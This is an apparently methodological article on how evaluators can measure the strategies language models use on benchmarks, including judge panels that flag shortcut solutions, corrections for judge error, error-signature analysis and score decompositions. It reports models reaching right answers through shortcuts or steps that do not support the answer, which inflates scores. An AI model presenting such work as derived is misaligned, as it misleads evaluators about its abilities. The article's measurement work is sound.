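The main set consists of 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard collection. The panel flagged 28.3% of the competition solutions and 37.4% of the HLE solutions, compared with 2.2% of a separate set of 603 solutions to easy textbook problems. Only stronger models were given the easy problems, which exaggerates the contrast. For the strongest current version from each model family, the rates were 2.2% on the easy problems, 16.1% on competition problems and 26.3% on HLE.

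These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, although a solution formally counts as a hack only if its answer is right. The share of right answers that the panel flagged is more relevant for judging a benchmark score. It ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference.

Derivation-adjusted accuracy removes the flagged answers from the score:

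derivation-adjusted accuracy = final-answer accuracy × (1 − share of right answers flagged as shortcuts)

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% correctly and the panel flagged 21.0% of those answers, which leaves 48.1 × 0.79 = 38.0%. The adjustment changes the order of the leading models:

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Right answers flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
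| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |

Kimi-K3 moves from second place to first, but the evidence for this change is weak. The 3.7-point difference in adjusted accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 7.6 points, given roughly 320 solutions per model and assuming the two scores are independent. Comparing the models on the same questions could narrow that margin. Kimi-K3 also gave no response to 7.2% of the questions. If its scores exclude those questions, counting them as failures would lower its adjusted accuracy to 38.7%, almost level with GPT-5.5.

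A stricter flagging rule could also explain Gemini's second place. Its solutions needed two votes out of two to be flagged, while those of GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 needed two out of three, so a Gemini solution was less likely to be flagged than one of the same quality from the other two models.

### Whether the rates are lower bounds

Ren and colleagues describe all their shortcut rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 40 shortcuts but wrongly flagged only 32 clean solutions. Those counts depend on how common shortcuts are. When there are few, the panel has little to miss and many clean solutions to flag by mistake. If h is the true share of shortcuts, the panel's error rates imply:

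share flagged = 0.61 × h + 0.17 × (1 − h)

When the true shortcut rate h is 35%, as in the labelled set, the panel flags 32% of solutions, which is an under-count. When h is 20%, it over-counts, flagging 26%, and with no shortcuts it still flags 17%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula for the rate at which the two kinds of error cancel. For this panel, that rate is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.39), or about 30%. If the error rates carried over to other solutions, the panel would over-count whenever h was below about 30%.

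If the panel's error rates were the same on easy problems, it would have flagged about 17% of those solutions even if every one had been clean. It flagged only 2.2%, so the error rates do not carry over unchanged. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. A test's sensitivity is the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. According to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. The same may be true of tests for shortcuts, since a judge has little to misread in a short textbook derivation.

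The choice of the 300 solutions probably had a similar effect. The first judge had flagged more than a third of them, so the set contained more clean solutions that looked suspicious, and fewer shortcuts that looked clean, than an ordinary mix would. On an ordinary mix, the panel would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more shortcuts.

An appendix to the study offers better support for the lower-bound claim. It uses the original single judge and applies the experts' findings separately to the solutions the judge had flagged and those it had cleared:

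shortcut share = flagged share × share of flags confirmed + cleared share × share of cleared solutions that are shortcuts

In physics, the judge flagged about 13% of the solutions. Experts confirmed 53.6% of its flags and found shortcuts in 16.7% of the solutions it had cleared, so the estimated share of solutions with shortcuts is 0.13 × 0.536 + 0.87 × 0.167, or about 22%. Ren and colleagues made this calculation for each model and subject, and their estimates rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from about 21% to about 38% in chemistry. Flagged solutions were over-represented, but this does not bias the estimates because the calculation treats flagged and cleared solutions separately.

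The judge therefore probably under-counts on hard problems for the three models whose solutions the experts read. But most of the increase comes from solutions the judge had cleared, so it depends on the experts being right about those, and only one expert labelled each. There are no expert labels for the other eight models or for easy problems, so the lower bound is only an assumption there.

### Correcting for mislabelling

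Solving the equation for the flagged share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. The result is:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The panel's sensitivity was 63/103, or 0.612, and its specificity was 158/190, or 0.832. Applying these to the three levels of difficulty gives:

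| Problems | Flagged share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Easy textbook | 2.2% | −33.0% |
| Competition | 28.3% | 25.9% |
| HLE | 37.4% | 46.4% |

A share cannot be negative, so a negative result means the error rates do not fit the data. A plausible result such as the 25.9% may be just as wrong, but readers cannot tell from the number alone.

The correction also has a margin of error. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes the uncertainty from the human labels. Without its adjustments for small samples, it is:

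standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + h² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)

Here p is the flagged share of n solutions, h is the corrected share, and a and b are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The experts labelled m₁ solutions as shortcuts and m₀ as clean. For the main set, the correction raises the share from 33.2% to 36.9%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 48%. About 90% of the variance comes from having only 293 expert labels, so running the judge on more solutions would barely narrow the interval.

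Evaluators can also estimate the interval by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge model to find similar pairs across reviews of 82 papers, and estimated the judge's error rates from 164 labelled pairs. The researchers redrew the papers and the error rates at random 10,000 times and repeated the correction each time. They drew whole papers because pairs from the same paper are related. When several models answer the same question, an evaluator should likewise draw whole questions. The study also applied the error rates to pairs of human reviewers, although the labelled set included no such pairs. It describes this step as plausible but untested.

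No correction works if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined judges of customer-transaction agents, points out that without human labels, a rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. The rate would be 0% whether the judge missed every shortcut or examined only clean solutions. The study also warns against measuring a judge's sensitivity on one unit of analysis and applying it to another. An evaluator estimating the share of solutions that use a shortcut should therefore measure the judge's errors on whole solutions, not on individual steps.

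### Comparing two versions of a model

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. If the judge has the same error rates for two versions of a model, then:

change in flagged share = J × change in true share

The panel's J was 0.44, so its labels can understate a change in strategy. A true fall of 20 points in shortcuts would appear as a fall of about 9.

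Differences in the judge's error rates between the two versions are more dangerous. Suppose both versions use shortcuts on 30% of questions, but the new one writes more polished solutions, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 61% to 50%. The flagged share then falls by 3.4 points even though the strategy mix is the same. Correcting both versions with the old error rates divides this false change by 0.44, which increases it to 7.6 points.

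Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case of this with LLM judges that graded answers as correct or incorrect. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates increased that apparent gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

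Ren and colleagues compared successive versions within three model families, using 289 shared problems and one outside judge for each family. The share of solutions flagged for shortcuts fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the Claude Opus family, it fell from 50.3% for version 4.5 to 20.4% for version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for version 4.8. That rise was about twice the margin of error and appeared with every judge they tried. But they did not measure the judges' error rates for each version, so part of any change may come from differences in how easily the judge recognises shortcuts.

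An evaluator who wants to know whether an update changed the strategy mix could work as follows:

1. For each question, list the methods that count as derivations before reading any solutions.
2. Mix the solutions from both versions and remove the version names and the marks.
3. Have at least two people independently label a sample from each version. Include solutions that the judge cleared and questions that both versions answered correctly.
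4. Run the same judge with the same prompt on all the solutions. Avoid judging a model with itself.
5. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and J for each version, with confidence intervals.
6. Correct each version's flagged share with its own error rates, and report the raw shares as well.

If J is low or clearly differs between the versions, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a more favourable correction. To estimate derivation-adjusted accuracy, the evaluator also needs the judge's error rates on right answers alone, because it may make different mistakes on those.

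### Forbidding shortcuts

A direct experiment is to tell the model not to use shortcuts. Ren and colleagues gave the three panel models four prompts that discouraged them and let the model reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously. Results for 1,008 solutions to hard problems under the standard prompt and two of the four are:

| Prompt | Final-answer accuracy | Solutions flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Declined to answer |
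|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| States how graders will award credit | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Requires a method before solving | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Ren and colleagues argue that if the models could have derived the answers they reached by shortcuts, forbidding shortcuts should have raised derivation-adjusted accuracy. That accuracy stayed almost the same or fell, so they conclude that much of the lost score had not come from the ability being tested.

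The strictest prompt also suppressed good solutions. It lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, of which 4.8 came from flagged answers and 3.4 from answers the panel considered clean. Claude Opus 4.7's adjusted accuracy fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's fell only from 43.2% to 42.6%. Some models may decline problems whose answers they could have derived. The milder prompt is better evidence for the argument because its 1.7-point drop in accuracy came entirely from flagged answers.

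On competition math problems, a prompt asking models to prove that their answer was the only possible one raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models may have replaced shortcuts with derivations they were already capable of producing. But a model given the grading rules can also present a guess more convincingly, and experts did not check these solutions.

### Strategy families for each problem

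Sorting solutions only into shortcuts and derivations doesn't show when a model switches between two valid methods. Yang and colleagues built finer categories for their 80 competition problems. They collected human solutions to each problem from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and grouped them by the decisive step in the argument, which gave a reference set of 217 strategies. Four models with similar scores on these problems differed widely in how many strategies they produced.

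One problem is to find the smallest positive m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². Two models found the solutions modulo 17 in different ways, then extended each to 17². The coders put both approaches in the same family because the extension was the decisive step. A third model wrote every solution as a power of a single number and solved for the exponent, so they put its approach in another family.

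The number of families depends on how finely the coders divide the solutions. For the problem about towers of 8 cubes, GPT-5.4 started with all 3⁸ = 6,561 colour sequences and subtracted those that used too many cubes of one colour. The coders put this method in the same family as adding up the cases by the colour of the missing cube, but another team might reasonably have separated the two. Comparing models using the same set of families is therefore more meaningful than counting the families for any one model.

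Two pairs of human coders independently labelled the solutions to 30 of the problems. They agreed on 93.3% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.87. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, then assigned 924 model-written strategies to families and decided whether each was valid:

| Label | Agreement between the judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy family | 85.4% | 0.81 |
| Valid or invalid | 93.9% | 0.65 |

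The judges agreed more often about validity than about the family, but kappa was lower for validity. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this can happen when one label is much more common than the others. The formula for kappa implies that chance agreement was about 83% for validity, since most strategies were valid, and about 25% for the family. An evaluator should report both raw agreement and kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends checking agreement for each category separately. An overall figure can hide very unreliable labels for a rare strategy. The paper also covers cases where a rater can choose more than one category.

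People settled the 184 cases where the judges disagreed. They also checked a sample of 261 family labels on which the judges had agreed, and chose a different family for 15% of them. If that sample was representative, people would also change about 15% of the unchecked labels. GPT-5.4 also labelled its own solutions, a conflict of interest that the shortcut panel avoided.

A model may also be able to use strategies that do not appear in a single run. On 20 of the problems, the four models together had produced 144 distinct strategies after the original run, 167 after a second and 177 after a third. An evaluator who finds a strategy in the new version's solutions but not in the old version's should rerun the old version before concluding that the strategy is new.

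Strategy families take a lot of expert work, and their labels have meaning only within one problem. To calculate a strategy mix for a whole benchmark, an evaluator must group the families into broader categories, such as algebraic and geometric methods. The evaluator can instead count the questions on which the model's usual family changed.

### Strategies learned as hidden variables

*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* describes a way to find categories without human labels. The method turns a trained model into two parts. A router reads the problem and draws a code, which is a list of numbers, and a generator writes a solution based on the problem and the code. Both parts are trained together to reproduce the original model's solutions, in the hope that different codes will come to represent different strategies.

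Standard training does not achieve this because the generator starts as a copy of the original model and can already reproduce the full range of solutions while ignoring the code. The remedy is to give more weight to tokens that were hard for the original model to predict, because choices of strategy tend to occur there. For example, a solution to 3x + 6 = 21 can subtract first and write 3x = 15, or divide first and write x + 2 = 7. After that choice, the remaining steps are almost fixed.

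Altabaa and Lafferty tested the method on six kinds of artificial task, including sorting, base conversion and linear equations, with three valid strategies for each. They took a code from one problem, reused it on another of the same kind and checked whether the strategy stayed the same. If the three strategies were equally common, codes with no meaning would pass this test a third of the time. Codes from standard training mostly failed, while the weighted version produced codes that kept their meaning from one problem to another.

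The codes' meanings changed with the kind of task. The same range of codes could stand for one way of sorting and an unrelated way of adding, so a person would have to interpret them separately for each kind. Codes learned separately from two versions of a model may not match either, so an evaluator would have to apply one set of codes to both versions.

So far the evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and from models that started with random weights, all first trained on the same artificial tasks. Every strategy in those tasks was valid, so the experiment did not test whether the codes can separate a shortcut from a derivation. Even if they can, someone would still have to read the solutions to learn which code stands for the shortcut.

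## Inferring the strategy from the pattern of errors

Some models answer without showing their working, and some developers hide the reasoning trace, so evaluators have no solutions to sort. Wrong answers can still suggest which strategy a model used, because each strategy has an error signature, which is the set of questions it tends to fail and the wrong answers it tends to give.

### Faulty subtraction

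Inferring a strategy from errors began with research on schoolchildren's arithmetic. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) describes a program that explains a student's mistakes by finding a "bug", a small fault in an otherwise correct procedure. The program was tested on 20,000 test items from 1,300 students. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) accept a bug only if it reproduces the answers to an entire test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones, a match that random slips are very unlikely to produce.

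*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit, so for 2975 + 1828 he wrote 3191 instead of 4803. The sum came from a word problem, so the teacher concluded that the boy had trouble with word problems too.

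Two bugs from Brown and VanLehn's catalogue show how students can get the same score using different methods. In the first, the student subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in every column. In the second, the student borrows ten for a column but forgets to reduce the next column by one.

| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrowing without reducing |
|---|---|---|---|
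| 57 − 23 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| 68 − 41 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 81 − 38 | 43 | 57 | 53 |
| 62 − 44 | 18 | 22 | 28 |

Both methods score 50%. A student who switched from one to the other would get the same mark on every question, so even a transition table would show no change, but the student's wrong answers would be different.

On 81 − 36, both methods give 55. In two-digit problems, the two methods give the same wrong answer whenever the lower units digit is exactly 5 more than the upper one, so a test made up of such problems could not distinguish the two bugs.

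Diagnosis by exact matching often fails. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs that diagnose subtraction errors could not classify about half of the children they analysed. This may be because children do not stick to one method. VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* describes "bug migration", in which a student replaces one bug with another within a short time.

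### Estimating the shares

A mixture model allows for both switching and slips. The evaluator lists the candidate strategies and gives every possible answer to a question a probability under each of them. The probability of observing an answer is then:

P(answer) = s₁ × P₁(answer) + … + s_K × P_K(answer)

Here s₁ to s_K are the shares of the K strategies in the mix, and P₁(answer) is the probability that strategy 1 gives that answer. A program searches for the shares that make the observed answers most probable. A latent-class model is similar but assumes that each solver uses one strategy for the whole test, so it multiplies each strategy's probabilities across all the questions before comparing strategies.

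Suppose two versions of a model each answer 100 subtraction problems that require borrowing, none of them like 81 − 36:

| The answer matches | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The correct procedure | 40 | 40 |
| Smaller digit from larger | 36 | 10 |
| Borrowing without reducing | 18 | 44 |
| None of these | 6 | 6 |

If slips are equally common with every method and almost never produce another method's answer, the best estimate of the slip rate is 6%, and each share is the count divided by 94. Accuracy stays at 40%, but the share of "smaller digit from larger" falls from 38% to 11%, and the share of "borrowing without reducing" rises from 19% to 47%.

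The model can also estimate which strategy produced a single answer:

P(strategy 1 | answer) = s₁ × P₁(answer) / P(answer)

If the old version answered 55 to 81 − 36, the error would be twice as likely to come from the first bug as from the second. The answer fits both bugs equally well, so that ratio reflects only their estimated shares.

### When the shares cannot be identified

The data can determine the share of each strategy only if no two mixes of strategies predict the same frequency for every answer. Right-or-wrong marks alone often fail this condition. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of multiple-choice questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 70% implies k is 60%. If the model can always rule out two wrong options before guessing, the same score implies k is 40%.

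Guessing may also favour one letter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) fitted know-or-guess models to the answers of 24 language models on 500 MMLU questions. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, chose "A" in 81% of its replies, so questions whose correct answer was "A" looked like questions it knew. Knowledge and letter preference predict the same answers when the options appear in only one order.

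Ali separated knowledge from letter preference by rotating the options, so that each correct answer appeared once at every letter. A model that knows an answer should get the question right in every rotation, while one that favors a letter should do better when the correct answer is at that letter. After overall skill, the strongest pattern in the marks followed the letter, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64, and hardly followed the question. Most of this effect depended on Llama-3.2-1B. Counting a question as known only if the model gets it right in all four rotations removes most lucky guesses, because a model guessing with fixed letter preferences has at most a 1/256 chance of getting all four right.

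The way evaluators run a test can also create false patterns. When Ali gave every question in a run the same random seed or the same worked examples, the model got groups of questions right or wrong together, although its knowledge was the same in every run. Twelve sets of runs with a separate seed for each answer showed no such pattern.

A mixture model can also misclassify answers when its list of strategies is incomplete. Without a category for unexplained answers, it will assign them to the closest listed strategy, even if the fit is poor. If the model has a "none of these" category and many answers fall into it, that is a reason to read those answers and look for a missing strategy.

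### Errors in multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, applied error analysis to language models that wrote out long multiplication. They compared each intermediate value with the correct one and checked whether it followed from the values before it. In 7 × 49, the written method computes 7 × 9 = 63, carries the 6, and adds it to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 34, so the answer is 343. Three kinds of error are possible:

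| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Local: a wrong result from correct inputs | 7 × 9 = 53 |
| Propagation: a valid step that uses an earlier wrong value | 28 + 5 = 33, after carrying the 5 from 53 |
| Restoration: a correct value from an invalid step | 28 + 5 = 34 |

Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones, which suggests that the models could carry out single steps but seldom completed a long chain without a mistake. Restoration errors matter most for judging a score because they can lead to a correct answer that the written steps do not support. Among the correct answers to 4-digit by 2-digit multiplications, a size not in the training examples, 82.3% had at least one error in the working. But the fine-tuned models failed almost completely on sizes outside their training range, so this percentage may be based on few correct answers.

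Dziri and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised products from pretraining. There are 810,000 ways to pair a 4-digit number with a 2-digit number, so the models are unlikely to have recalled the whole answer in many of these cases. They may have computed part of the answer without relying on the written steps.

Dziri and colleagues also predicted which digits a model could get right without doing the full calculation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. The models learned both patterns. A correct last digit is weak evidence of a shortcut, because long multiplication also finds it in one step. First digits that stay correct on long products are stronger evidence, because mistakes in long multiplication would have built up by the time it reached them. To see whether a model computes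 digits separately, researchers would have to examine its internal circuits.

### Errors in decoding ciphers

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses a task for which different strategies predict different accuracy curves. The model must decode a shift cipher, in which every letter is moved a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, so with a shift of 3, "CAT" becomes "FDW". A shift of 13 takes the most steps to reverse if the model can count in either direction, but it is also by far the most common shift online, where people use it to hide spoilers. Accuracy should therefore be lowest at 13 if it depends on the number of steps, but highest there if it depends on familiarity.

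| How the model decodes | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact procedure | 100% at every shift |
| Error-prone counting in the shorter direction | Falls up to a shift of 13, then recovers |
| Memorization | Peaks at 13 |
| Preference for probable text | Higher when the answer is a common word |

GPT-4 averaged 32% accuracy on shift ciphers when it wrote out the decoding one letter at a time. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, jumped at 13 and recovered as the shift approached 25. At a shift of 13, it decoded 70% of common words but only 26% of improbable letter strings. In a regression, the number of steps, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer all had significant effects. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 combined error-prone reasoning with memorization and a preference for probable text.

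GPT-4's wrong letters supported the idea that it counted in both directions. With a shift of 22, the decoder can go back 22 places or forward 4, and either turns F into J. GPT-4 sometimes went back 4 places instead, which gives B. Random slips would not have favoured B.

GPT-4's preference for probable text also showed when its final answer did not match the letters it had written. With a shift of 4, it wrote at least one wrong letter but still gave the right answer for 34 of 100 common words, compared with 1 of 100 improbable strings.

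These results do not show what share of answers came from each strategy. A regression shows that a factor affects accuracy, but a single process influenced by all three factors could produce the same curve as switching between three processes. "Memorization" is also ambiguous, because it could mean recalling whole strings or knowing which letters correspond at a given shift. GPT-4 scored 26% at a shift of 13 and 8% at a shift of 4 even on improbable strings, which it is unlikely to have seen before, so it had probably learned the letter correspondences for a shift of 13. The study also covers only one task and models from 2023 and 2024.

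### Failures that reveal little about the method

Before comparing error patterns, an evaluator should set aside responses that contain no answer. These are scored as wrong, but they give no wrong answer to compare with those a strategy would produce. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, recorded whether each response ended normally and contained a readable answer before they graded it. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen models reached the limit before giving an answer in 49 of 450 responses to MATH problems, compared with 5 of 300 for DeepSeek models. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, DeepSeek had no such failures.

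Some apparent errors are correct answers that the grading program failed to recognise. Yang and Hou had three judge models recheck 164 MATH answers that the program had not accepted, and all three judged 118 of them correct. In one comparison, the regrading moved DeepSeek from 7.9 points behind Qwen to 6.9 points ahead. This reversal is weak evidence about which model is better, because the recheck for that comparison covered 70 DeepSeek answers but only 24 Qwen answers. Still, evaluators should check the grading before trying to explain the errors.

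In long tasks, a model can also lose its place. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, gave models a text of random words to copy, with rules for replacing some of them. A program aligned each answer with the correct text and separated three failures: skipping or repeating text, applying a rule wrongly, and replacing a word that no rule covered. The three rates combine as follows:

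share of correct words = S × [π × H + (1 − π) × (1 − F)]

Here S is the share of positions at which the answer still lines up with the text, and π is the share of words that the rules cover. H is the rate of correct replacements and F is the rate of stray ones, both measured only where the texts line up. For GPT-4o mini, S was 66.8%, H was 94.6% and F was 0.66%, and the rules covered about 10% of the aligned words. The formula gives about 66% correct words. It would give about 99% if the answer had stayed aligned with the text throughout.

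An earlier scoring method compared the texts line by line. If a model copied four lines of a seven-line text, repeated lines 2 to 4 and then finished correctly, the method compared the repeated lines with lines 5 to 7 and wrongly counted rule failures. At most 16% of the failures it recorded for GPT-4o mini were rule errors the model made without losing its place in the text.

Separating the failures also showed that when the rules covered more of the words, two Gemini models became less likely to apply a rule wrongly but more likely to make stray replacements. This fits a growing bias towards replacing words, which a single score could hide because the two effects partly offset each other.

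*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tries to locate failures using questions that each test mainly one skill: calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts or finding mistakes. Some of the factual recall questions name the required theorem and others do not. A model that succeeds only when the theorem is named can apply it but does not recall it unprompted.

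In a comparison of Qwen3 models after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, the reinforcement-learning versions had fairly even skill profiles. The fine-tuned versions often improved sharply in one skill, such as calculation or finding mistakes, but fell below the original model at simulation and at listing cases. These profiles can show where to look for a change of method, but each skill score is still an accuracy. A model can use a counting formula to answer a question meant to test listing, so a lower score does not show which method it stopped using.

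### Error consistency

Evaluators can also compare two models' errors without listing any strategies. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency, which measures whether two systems get the same questions right and wrong more often than their accuracies predict. If the systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is:

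expected = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa for the two systems' marks, with this figure as the chance agreement.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If both are right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10, the observed agreement is 0.80 and the error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. For the transition table of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the observed agreement is 0.82 and the expected agreement is 0.57, which gives an error consistency of 0.59.

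According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025), two equally accurate systems would have an error consistency of 0.59 if the second copied the first's mark, right or wrong, on 59% of questions and was independent on the rest.

In the original study, image-recognition networks were very consistent with one another, but on two of the sets of altered images their consistency with people was close to zero. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann took this as evidence that people and networks use different strategies. High consistency is weaker evidence of a shared strategy, because different methods can produce the same errors. For example, the two faulty subtraction methods fail on exactly the same two-digit problems, so their error consistency is 1.

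A large gain in accuracy also limits how high error consistency can be. Suppose a model improves from 80% to 98% and still gets every question right that it got right before. The observed agreement is 0.82 and the expected agreement is 0.788, so the error consistency is only about 0.15. An evaluator could mistake this low value for a sign of a new method when the model had only stopped making slips. Klein and colleagues also show that the measure is 0 whenever exactly one system is perfect, and undefined when both are. Even with 400 questions, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, and they recommend estimating the interval by resampling the questions.

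### Agreement on wrong answers

Comparing the wrong answers would separate the two subtraction bugs, but unrelated models often choose the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found agreement well above the one-third expected from random choice among three wrong options, especially between accurate models. Models that solve a problem in different ways may still choose the same wrong option if it looks plausible.

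The comparison therefore needs a baseline for each question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs every model five times and counts how often two models give the same wrong answer. Its baseline is the agreement expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers to that question coincide. Agreement above the baseline is better evidence that the two models share something, though that could be training data instead of a strategy.

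All these methods need errors to analyse, and the best models make few on older benchmarks. A model that scores 98% on 500 questions makes 10 errors. If 4 of them match one strategy's signature, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 12% to 74%. The errors also tend to come from the hardest questions, so they may be poor evidence of how the model solved the other 490. Running the model several times on the benchmark produces more errors, but mostly on the same few questions. Harder questions would produce errors on new material, but the model might use a different strategy on them.

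## Splitting a score change into strategy choice and strategy accuracy

Once an evaluator has estimated a model's strategy mix and within-strategy accuracies before and after an update, simple arithmetic can divide the change in score into three parts. Economists use the same calculation, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study pay gaps. Final-answer accuracy is the sum of share × accuracy over all strategies, so the change in accuracy is the sum of three effects:

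choice effect = sum of (change in share × old accuracy)

execution effect = sum of (old share × change in accuracy)

interaction = sum of (change in share × change in accuracy)

The word "choice" means only that the shares changed. It does not imply that the model made a deliberate decision.

Consider again the two models that both scored 70%, and treat the second as an update of the first. Derivation falls from 80% to 40% of questions and stays 75% accurate, while interpolation rises from 20% to 60% of questions and from 50% to 66.7% accuracy. In percentage points, the effects are:

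| | Derivation | Interpolation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | −0.4 × 75 = −30 | 0.4 × 50 = +20 | −10 |
| Execution | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 16.7 = +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Interaction | −0.4 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 16.7 = +6.7 | +6.7 |
| Sum | −30 | +30 | 0 |

If interpolation accuracy had stayed at 50%, the switch would have lowered the score by 10 points. Better interpolation would have added 3.3 points with the old mix of strategies. It added another 6.7 because the model now interpolates on more questions.

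A large change in the strategy mix can also have almost no effect on accuracy. *Children’s Arithmetic Strategy Use and Strategy Change* reports how often children used five strategies in Grades 3 and 4, and how accurate each strategy was. The share of mental computation rose from 33.0% to 39.8%, and total accuracy rose from 60% to 67%. These figures give a choice effect of only +0.2 points, an execution effect of +5.8 and an interaction of +0.8. The choice effect is small because mental computation mostly replaced strategies that had been about as accurate in Grade 3.

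### How the baseline and the categories change the result

The calculation above uses the old version as its baseline. Using the new version's accuracies and shares instead gives a different split of the same zero:

| Baseline | Choice | Execution | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | −10 | +3.3 | +6.7 |
| New version | −3.3 | +10 | −6.7 |
| Average of the two | −6.7 | +6.7 | 0 |

The switch in strategies would have lowered the score by 10 points at the old accuracies, but it lowers it by 3.3 at the new ones. The two choice effects can even have opposite signs. If interpolation had improved to 80%, the choice effect would be −10 points with the old baseline and +2 with the new one. Averaging removes the interaction by adding half of it to each of the other effects, but this hides how much the result depends on the baseline. An evaluator should pick the baseline before seeing the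 results and report the interaction separately.

How strategies are grouped into categories matters at least as much. Suppose "interpolation" consists of two templates, one right 80% of the time and the other 40%. The old version used the better template for a quarter of its interpolated answers, so 50% of those answers were right. The new version uses it for two thirds, which raises the figure to 66.7%. If the templates are treated as separate categories, no strategy has become more accurate, so the execution effect and the interaction are both zero. The choice effect is also zero, because the loss from using derivation less cancels the gain from using the better template more.

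### When strategies get different questions

The decomposition treats a strategy's accuracy as a property of the strategy, but it also depends on the questions on which the model uses it. In this example, two strategies are equally good, with 90% accuracy on easy questions and 30% on hard ones:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 36 of 40 right (90%) | 3 of 10 right (30%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |
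| Strategy B | 9 of 10 right (90%) | 12 of 40 right (30%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

Strategy A looks 36 points better only because the model uses it mostly on easy questions, which is a selection effect. If an update made the model use A on every question, its score would stay at 60%, but the decomposition would report a choice effect of +18 points, offset by −18 points of execution and interaction. An evaluator could conclude that the model had adopted a better strategy and become worse at it, when neither had happened.

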